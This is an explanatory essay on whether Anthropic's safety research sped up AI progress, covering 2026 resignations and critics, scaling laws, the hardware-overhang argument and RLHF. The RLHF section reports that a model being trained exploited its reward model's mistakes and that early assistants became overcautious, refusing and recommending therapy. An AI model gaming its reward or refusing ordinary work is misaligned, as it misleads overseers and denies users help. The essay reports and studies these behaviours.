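Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He meant AI far beyond human ability that builds its own successors. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would act as responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he thought both companies cared more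 about beating their competitors than about safety.

Coxon thus accused Anthropic of acting on the belief that Hendrycks and Mazeika had criticized in 2022. He did not say its safety research was fake. If his account is accurate, the staff's concern about safety is sincere and one of their reasons for racing. That counts against the idea that Anthropic's safety message is only marketing, but it supports the charge that the message helps recruit and keep people who build frontier models.

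Two current employees publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He clarified that he considered today's models low risk and thought Anthropic was trying its best, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Samuel Marks, head of the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". His comment supports the side-effects charge because it casts doubt on the long-term safety benefit that would have to outweigh any spillover.

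Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving the team. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He said many safety researchers felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, while continuing might make them participants in enormous harm. Benton, who was about to join the evaluator METR, called for more disclosure, incident reporting and independent assessment. He thought that merely holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win.

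Benton said the problem was "not about one particular company", and he did not accuse Anthropic of disguising capabilities research. As a member of the safety team, he might have noticed if it had, but he was writing about competition and public oversight, so his silence is weak evidence that it did not. His account supports the narrower claim that sincere safety researchers can work inside a company without being able to slow it down.

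Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. Better safeguards than its rivals' would support Anthropic's claim to be more careful, but they would not answer Coxon's complaint, because even the most careful company can be part of a race that none should be running.

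### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They also said it had quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its interests. They concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

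The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led the effort, although its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes it as having joined a coalition. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the CAIS newsletter, states that CAIS led the statement, and the statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

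The signatories had little else in common. They included Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Soares, who had talked to Tallinn in 2021 about his investment. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. So did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Some signatories had business interests in the outcome, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI and now runs another AI company.

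This breadth shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one faction, but it also limits what the signatories can jointly claim. An accelerationist has no reason to complain that safety research sped up AI progress. The signatories share a dislike of the company's branding and growing power, so the statement mainly makes the reputation charge. It names no piece of research that Anthropic mislabelled and gives no measurement of spillover, although Hendrycks, who signed it, had called for such measurements four years earlier.

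CAIS made more specific accusations in the announcement, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). It said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to stock-market investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first accusation is in tension with the claim that safety branding attracts investors. If Anthropic sold them the prospect of faster AI development, they had an ordinary commercial reason to buy. Its prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. The branding may still matter more to employees and the public, whose support Anthropic cannot win by promising high returns.

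Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US and another signatory, singles out Anthropic even though she thinks other companies may be worse. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she called it perhaps "the most insidious AI company" because it had popularized the idea that superintelligence can be built safely if Anthropic builds it. On this argument, the company's reputation lowers resistance to the whole industry. Surveys showing that people who trust Anthropic are no more willing than others to accept frontier development would count against her. Clear public warnings from the company would also count against her, and Hubinger's admission that it has no plan for superintelligence is hard to reconcile with a simple promise of safety. But a frank warning can also increase trust in the people who give it, so it does not fully answer her argument.

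The reaction to the stock-market launch suggests that some of this tolerance has run out. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on its first day of trading, and Coxon was among the speakers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former allies who now oppose the company no longer shield it from criticism, though their earlier support may have helped it when it was small and most needed staff.

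Anthropic's general reply is that it never hid its commercial purpose. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), its chief executive listed making useful products alongside speaking honestly about risks. After the launch, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a stronger reply than a statement of values because it can cost the company sales. But like the earlier Mythos delay, it need not slow the company's own research, so it is a less direct answer to the accusation that Anthropic is racing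 to build self-improving AI.

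## Scaling laws and the growth of computing power

Remmelt Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders rests largely on work they did at OpenAI before they started the company. Part of that work was a study of scaling. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model, train it on more text or use more computing power to train it. Four of the paper's ten authors later helped to found Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, Tom Brown worked on the software, and Dario Amodei gave guidance throughout.

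### The formulas

The team trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. For each model they measured the loss, the average penalty for its predictions of the next token. When only one ingredient was in short supply, the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the ingredient by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With *N* for parameters, *D* for training tokens and *C* for computing power, the fitted laws are

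*L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076*

*L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095*

*L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050*

The constants *N₀*, *D₀* and *C₀* depend on details such as how the software splits text into tokens, and have no deeper meaning. The exponents show how quickly the loss falls.

| Ingredient | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
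| Computing power | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. For a model with a loss of 3.0, this brings the loss down to about 2.67 and raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from 5.0% to 6.9%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computing power.

These gains are small and expensive, so the laws were valuable mainly for their reliability. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening over more than six orders of magnitude, although they knew the curves must flatten eventually. They also found that a network's shape hardly mattered. Its ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A company could therefore improve its models by using more chips, without waiting for a better design.

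### Dividing a larger budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so *C ≈ 6ND*, where *C* is compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the size of the model must halve the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated the best split and advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, with *N* growing as *C^0.73* and *D* as *C^0.27*.

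On Kaplan's figures, the most compute-efficient approach was to train a very large model and stop well before it converged, even though the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models and used three methods to estimate how best to divide computing power between model size and training data. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that size and data should grow about equally as computing power increases.

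| Increase in computing power | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |

One of the three methods used a formula that shows why the division matters:

*L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little training data. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term, so a developer who pays for more parameters but neglects data still has a high third term.

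Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models and took readings partway through, before the rate had come down. Those readings made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Kaplan's team had also relied mainly on much smaller models than Hoffmann's team used.

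Kaplan and colleagues reported that their laws for data and computing power could not both hold indefinitely. If data grew as slowly as they advised, the law for data implied that the loss would eventually fall only as *C^−0.03*, more slowly than the *C^−0.05* of the law for computing power. They estimated that the laws would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days, though they said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A petaflop-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 a few months later took about 3,600 petaflop-days by the formula *6ND*. If data grows in step with model size, as Hoffmann's team advised, the law for data gives an exponent of about 0.048 and the contradiction nearly disappears.

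Hoffmann's team tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tests and took less computing power to run. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

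### From the formulas to GPT-3

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay on AI safety that several of its future founders developed scaling laws in 2019 and that the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), supports this account. It credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. Brown, Benjamin Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Jack Clark all co-wrote the paper and later went to Anthropic.

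*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (Ellen, 2025) reproduces book passages in which Karen Hao reports how the decision came about. Alec Radford had built the first GPT model at OpenAI. Amodei wanted a language model capable enough for work on human feedback, so he teamed up with Radford, and their teams produced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the only holdout at Microsoft on investing in OpenAI. He came round enough for the deal to go ahead.

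As part of that investment, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available for AI training. Developers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued that growing more gradually would be more scientific and predictable. He insisted, with the support of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), OpenAI gave the project 50 to 60% of its computing power, and GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars.

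GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues found that it could often perform a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, and that larger models were better at this.

Amodei was one of the main people behind the leap, but Ellen concedes that his own essay gives Amodei's circle too much credit for GPT, since Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models and Radford co-led the team. The other founders also had their own reasons for scaling. Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible, and Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile. Without Amodei, OpenAI might well have built a smaller GPT-3 or built it later, but it would probably have kept enlarging its language models.

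The OpenAI team already had the scaling law results in 2019, so it did not need to publish them to build GPT-3. Publication helped OpenAI's rivals. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that Kaplan's findings had led the field to train ever larger models, and that many developers had followed GPT-3 in using about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
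| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

This is strong evidence of copying, because it comes from a competitor with no stake in the dispute over Anthropic and because the copies shared the original's mistake. The mistake also limits how much the advice could have sped up AI. The advice encouraged rivals to spend more, but they wasted part of the money on models too big for their data. DeepMind's correction gave every developer a better model for the same price, and nobody presented it as safety research.

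Kaplan and colleagues did not present their paper as safety research. Its introduction and discussion concern the performance of language models and give no safety reason for the work. By Anthropic's 2023 definitions, it was capabilities research. The charge that capabilities research was mislabelled as safety research is therefore weak against the paper itself, but stronger against the reasons people gave for scaling, which did appeal to safety.

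### Forecasting as a safety reason

The researchers who discovered scaling laws had early evidence that AI could advance quickly. Anthropic wrote that many of its staff had believed since 2019 that very rapid progress was likely, and that this belief led them to treat safety as urgent. Clark told Big Technology that anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person "can't help but be concerned" about safety.

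The broad forecast about scaling was right. In 2019 Anthropic's future founders thought that progress might stall on logical reasoning, long-term memory or image processing, but by 2023 the company reported that several of these obstacles had been overcome. In 2025 Big Technology described Amodei as perhaps the purest believer in scaling among the leaders of AI research, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Meta thought that human-level AI would take further breakthroughs. Progress since then has been closer to the fast pace Amodei expected, though it has not come from larger models alone.

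Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its particular abilities, which seriously limits their use for safety. Researchers could know that loss will fall by 11% without knowing whether the model will learn to write working code or to deceive its users. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with economic growth, whose smooth total does not show the inventions behind it. Anthropic argues that large models differ from small ones through "sudden, unpredictable changes", and gives this as a reason to study large models directly. Scaling laws provide less warning of specific dangers the more often such changes occur.

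The same forecast is useful to people with no interest in safety. Investors can use a curve that alarms safety researchers to estimate what they would gain by buying more chips. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes an October 2020 workshop where one participant said that the growth of abilities with scale felt "like a law of physics or thermodynamics". People who believe that growth is this regular have good reason to spend money on scaling.

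OpenAI could have warned that models would go on improving without explaining how to divide computing power between model size and training data. The curve relating loss to computing power was enough for the warning, and the explanation mainly helps people who plan to train a model. Outsiders would have found the warning harder to check, but the forecasting argument justifies publishing at most half of what the paper contained.

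### Getting ahead in order to be careful

OpenAI had warned publicly that GPT-2 could be misused, and a larger model would be more dangerous. According to Hao, Amodei concluded that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. That way, careful people would encounter each new kind of system first, while it was still fairly weak, and have time to make it safe before less careful rivals caught up.

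The plan depended on keeping the lead and controlling the release, and neither happened. OpenAI began offering commercial access to GPT-3 in June 2020, the month after the paper appeared. Amodei led the team that built the models but did not control decisions about releasing them. He told Big Technology that such things "are not things that you control just by training the models". Ellen writes that Amodei apparently felt Altman had misled him about the release.

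Publication also reduced OpenAI's lead. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's code for about nine months, but it had described its methods, and an outside programmer, Connor Leahy, used the descriptions to train his own version. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Researchers at Meta pressed for similar resources, were refused, and gathered what computing power they could on their own.

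The scaling also produced models on which researchers could test safety methods, including human feedback. But Amodei has since likened the models of 2023 to bacteria as subjects for alignment research, and GPT-3 was weaker than those. By that standard, researchers learned little from the lead of 2020 about the dangers that concern him most.

Anthropic's founding removed one of these weaknesses, since its leaders decide when to release a model, but it also added a competitor. The founders' own research on scaling laws gave them a reason to hurry. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws had put the group "on a clock", because the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising and starting later might be impossible.

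### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that AI developers could use but do not yet use. Suppose developers hold back for some years while chip production continues. When one of them then trains a model on 100 times the usual computing power, Kaplan's law predicts that loss will fall 21% at once. If developers had scaled up steadily, the same fall would have come in two steps of 11%, with time in between to find and fix problems. On this argument, early scaling makes AI safer because it leaves less unused computing power for a sudden jump.

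Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, called this a fairly common argument in OpenAI's early days. In a passage Ellen quotes, he wrote that the effect seemed real in hindsight, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the safety community could have done if progress had been slower five years earlier. Altman similarly wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that shorter timelines probably meant a slower and safer final stage. Both men had helped to speed up language models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

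There was probably some computing overhang in the 2010s. Anthropic wrote that the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year, doubling seven times as fast as under Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Better chips alone cannot explain this growth. Developers were also using many more chips per model, and for a time they could draw on chips that already existed.

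Ellen's best objection is that when developers use more chips, manufacturers make more, so the stock may not shrink. GPT-3 fits this objection well. Microsoft supplied the supercomputer for it as part of an investment that an enlarged GPT-2 had helped to secure. GPT-3 did not run on idle machines that somebody would otherwise have used for a sudden jump.

The argument also depends on a judgement about when time is most valuable. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during the final rise to very powerful AI is worth more than a year beforehand, because researchers will then have access to the relevant systems. But it accepts that other safety gains could outweigh this one, and that the link between early scaling and smoother progress might not hold over long periods. A breakthrough in chips or a sudden influx of capital could still cause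 a jump. So could the end of a moratorium on large training runs if chip production had continued during it, though limiting chip production as well would avoid that problem.

The argument is a weak defence of further scaling today. Companies sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, and orders of that size add to the supply of chips. The argument remains plausible for the period before GPT-3, but nobody has measured how large the overhang was or how much of it early scaling removed.

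### Earlier discoveries of scaling

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) had measured such laws at the Chinese company Baidu more than two years before the founders did, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data, using about 50 years of graphics-chip time. Error fell as a power law in all four fields. For language models, the exponents lay between 0.06 and 0.09, close to Kaplan's 0.095 for data, even though the Baidu team used older network designs. Better designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

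Hestness and colleagues also wrote that predictable curves could help developers set accuracy targets, make decisions about collecting data and estimate how much computing power they would need. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) then related error to both model size and the amount of data, four months before Kaplan's paper. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work and named Hestness's Baidu study among the closest to their own.

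Earlier work only partly defends Amodei, because he helped with some of it. He joined Baidu in November 2014 and co-wrote a speech-recognition study that Hestness's team cited for finding power-law gains from more data. He told Big Technology that the "very smooth trends" he saw there had a big impact on him. The Baidu results still show that the basic discovery did not depend on OpenAI or on anyone's interest in safety.

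Kaplan's team added a law for computing power and a rule for allocating it, concluding that data could grow more slowly than model size. A rule based on the earlier Baidu paper might have been different, because Hestness's team found that the best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data. The two teams were answering different questions, since Hestness's team did not fix the amount of computing power, but a developer who had followed the Baidu paper would have had less reason to neglect data.

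Models were already growing before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues listed earlier models with 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters, and organisations other than OpenAI had built the last three. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest of these. The founders therefore greatly accelerated growth that was already under way.

Hao goes further and concludes that no other company put "unqualified sums" into scaling until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. At Google, Jeff Dean had urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. This supports Ellen's view that the leap to GPT-3 was not inevitable in 2020. It also weakens the idea that the scaling laws alone set off the race, since rivals had known about them for almost three years before ChatGPT's release.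 Some had acted on them, as Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG show, but a popular product was needed to bring in investment on today's scale.

### Scaling research at Anthropic and since

Anthropic continued to study scaling after its founding. Its 2022 paper *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* examined what happens when a small part of the training text appears many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as badly as one half its size, although 90% of its training tokens were still unique. The repetition heavily damaged both the model's ability to copy patterns from earlier in a text and the internal mechanisms behind that ability.

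The study was useful for interpretability because it connected a change in overall performance to particular parts of the network. It also gave every developer a reason to remove duplicates from training data, which improves models at no extra cost. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a theoretical paper published by outside researchers five months later, cites it alongside the earlier OpenAI studies. The citation shows that people read the work, but not that any rival used it to improve a model, and developers already had other reasons to clean their data.

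Scaling laws are now ordinary engineering tools. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to the results and uses it to choose the model size and amount of data for one expensive run. Kaplan's exponents have not proved universal. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that the estimates depend on the model and the method, and keeps only the broader lesson that developers must balance size against data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann's results, cites evidence that high-quality text needs fewer tokens per parameter. Researchers also fit separate laws for particular kinds of material. One example, listed in *‘AI scaling’ directory*, is a 2025 study whose title describes computer code as more "data-hungry".

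Many developers now deliberately train on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 minimise the cost of training, but a company with millions of users also pays each time the model answers. A smaller model trained for longer costs more to train than the model the formulas recommend, but less to run. Much of the recent progress has also come from training after pretraining and from using more computing power when the model answers. Scaling laws for pretraining loss therefore account for less of a model's capability than they did when Anthropic's founders used them to plan GPT-3.

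## Human feedback training and the rise of chat assistants

GPT-3 was powerful but awkward to use, because a customer who wanted an answer had to write text that a good answer would naturally follow. RLHF helped turn such models into assistants that respond to plain requests. Researchers concerned about safety did much to develop the method, which then became a standard way to build commercial chatbots. Anthropic's part is harder to determine, because the method is older than the company and OpenAI built ChatGPT with its own version.

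### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which developers have often already fine-tuned on human-written example answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Some teams collect several comparisons at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

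Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is usually a copy of a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, *r*. For each pair, the training program computes

*loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)*, where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)*

The function *σ* converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0, the difference of 1 becomes a 73% predicted chance that a person will prefer the first answer. The loss is 0.31 if the person does prefer it and 1.31 if they prefer the second, and the larger loss leads the program to adjust the reward model's weights more strongly. Adding ten points to every score would not change the prediction or the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

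Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts and learns by reinforcement to write ones that score highly. Its reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

*r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]*

Here *π* is the probability the model now gives the answer, and *π₀* is the probability it gave at the start. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose an answer scores 2.0, training has made it 22,000 times as probable, and *β* is 0.02. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 1.8.

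The penalty is there because the reward model imitates human judgement, and is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. A language model that drifts far enough can find answers that score well but that people dislike. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's main paper on the method. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of the two. Both reward models gave its answers similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit that reward model's mistakes.

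### From simulated robots to language

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its authors came mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Anthropic's future founders Amodei and Brown. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and taught one robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to reward with a formula. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot the backflip.

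In the paper's introduction, Christiano and colleagues gave both a safety reason and a capabilities reason for the work. A robot that follows a badly chosen reward formula may satisfy the formula without doing what people want. They linked this problem to concerns about misaligned AI, and wrote that solving it could also extend the reach of machine learning. Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings and comparisons, and the formula for turning scores into preferences dates from 1952. The team added a way to train large neural networks with a practical amount of human feedback.

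OpenAI researchers next applied the method to language models, mostly for summarising text. Anthropic's founders made their largest contribution to RLHF at OpenAI, before Anthropic opened in 2021.

### Anthropic's first assistant

Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of uncertainty and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive answers and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts. The team acknowledged that these aims are partly subjective and can conflict.

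"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) argued that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for studying narrow or theoretical problems, because no general and highly capable AI existed to experiment on, but that language models had removed this excuse. The team therefore set out to build a general text assistant, which was a sensible way to study alignment and also the kind of product that Anthropic and its rivals would soon sell.

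The paper did not yet train an assistant by RLHF. Its simplest method was a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. A model given this prompt tends to continue in the same manner. Because the model has to process the prompt each time, the team also trained a copy to match, without the prompt, the predictions the original made with it, a technique they called context distillation. This saves computing power and leaves more room for the user's text. People only slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it about 53% of the time.

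Askell and colleagues also reported two findings useful to anyone planning to use RLHF. They compared models that learn from rankings with models that imitate good examples. Learning from rankings worked much better than imitation when answers varied by degree, as summaries do, but only a little better when an answer was simply right or wrong. They also found that a reward model needs fewer human comparisons if it first trains on public data that already contains preferences, such as votes on Reddit and on the question site Stack Exchange. Human comparisons are expensive, so this lowers the cost of an alignment method and of a commercial chatbot by the same amount.

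### Separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's 2022 paper applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The team hired workers through the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork. To collect data on helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with any task they liked and chose the better of two answers. To collect data on harmlessness, they tried to get harmful answers, such as advice on robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful of the two.

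| Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the good-behaviour prompt distilled into it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several attempts (usually 16) as judged by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A series of RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |

The last row comes from what the team called online training. For about five weeks, workers compared answers from the newest models, and the team used these comparisons to train new reward models and language models roughly once a week. Better models produce better answers, and comparing those teaches the reward model to tell a good answer from an excellent one. To check that the gain did not come only from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on an even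 mixture of all three kinds of data to the one trained on only the earliest data.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Some early assistants became useless on sensitive subjects and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team traced this partly to how they had collected the data. Models easily learn to refuse, and it is harder to teach them a better response. Because the workers had always picked the more harmful answer, the data contained plenty of behaviour to avoid but no examples of a skilful reply to a dangerous request. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem, and larger reward models handled both aims better.

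This conflict matters for spillover because it separates helpfulness from harmlessness, which the phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" joins. Helpfulness training makes a better product. However, the team found that assistants trained only for helpfulness were easier to misuse. Harmlessness training reduces misuse but makes the model somewhat less helpful. Nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's comparisons concerned helpfulness, so a critic can fairly say that most of the labelling for this alignment paper went toward the commercially valuable goal, though the team could not have studied the conflict without a helpful assistant.

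The paper also reported that, for much of the training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the distance from the starting model, measured by the average of the logarithm in the penalty term. The team's explanation is that a small change of size *δ* raises the reward in proportion to *δ* but the distance in proportion to *δ²*. When reward was plotted against this square root, the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel, so a developer might train a small model and use its line to predict how well a larger one would do. This would help developers plan RLHF runs, much as scaling laws help them plan pretraining. The team also guessed that as long as a model stays on the line, training brings out behaviour it already had and teaches it no new skills. If so, RLHF makes existing abilities easier to use and sell without raising the limit on what a model can do.

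### Releasing the data

Anthropic put its helpfulness comparisons online with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. Bai and colleagues argued that alignment data should be a public good. They wanted other researchers to be able to check results, and feared that AI would become less safe overall if companies guarded alignment data as a commercial advantage. They accepted that language models can do harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data".

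That claim is too strong. The same paper warned that someone could reverse the training signal to produce a harmful model, and that the method could be used for censorship, fraud and misinformation. Its discussion of wider effects leaves out the possibility that rivals would use the data to build better products and so speed up the race. This was the main risk of releasing the helpfulness comparisons, and Anthropic later gave it as its reason for not publishing capabilities research.

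### What ChatGPT could have taken from Anthropic

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues publish their work on games and simulated robots |
| December 2021 | Anthropic publishes its first assistant experiments |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper |
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its RLHF paper |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude and keeps it for safety research |
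| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| By March 2023 | Anthropic has begun to deploy Claude |

The InstructGPT paper had already shown RLHF's commercial value. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and relied partly on prompts from customers already trying earlier versions.

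OpenAI (2022) wrote at ChatGPT's launch that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked the model's answers. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI therefore had the method and the model by about the time Anthropic's RLHF paper came out, so the core of ChatGPT cannot have come from that paper.

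Anthropic did influence OpenAI's vocabulary. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues described an aligned model as "helpful, honest, and harmless" and credited Anthropic's 2021 paper for the phrase. Amanda Askell, the lead author of Anthropic's paper, was also a co-author of the InstructGPT paper for her earlier work at OpenAI.

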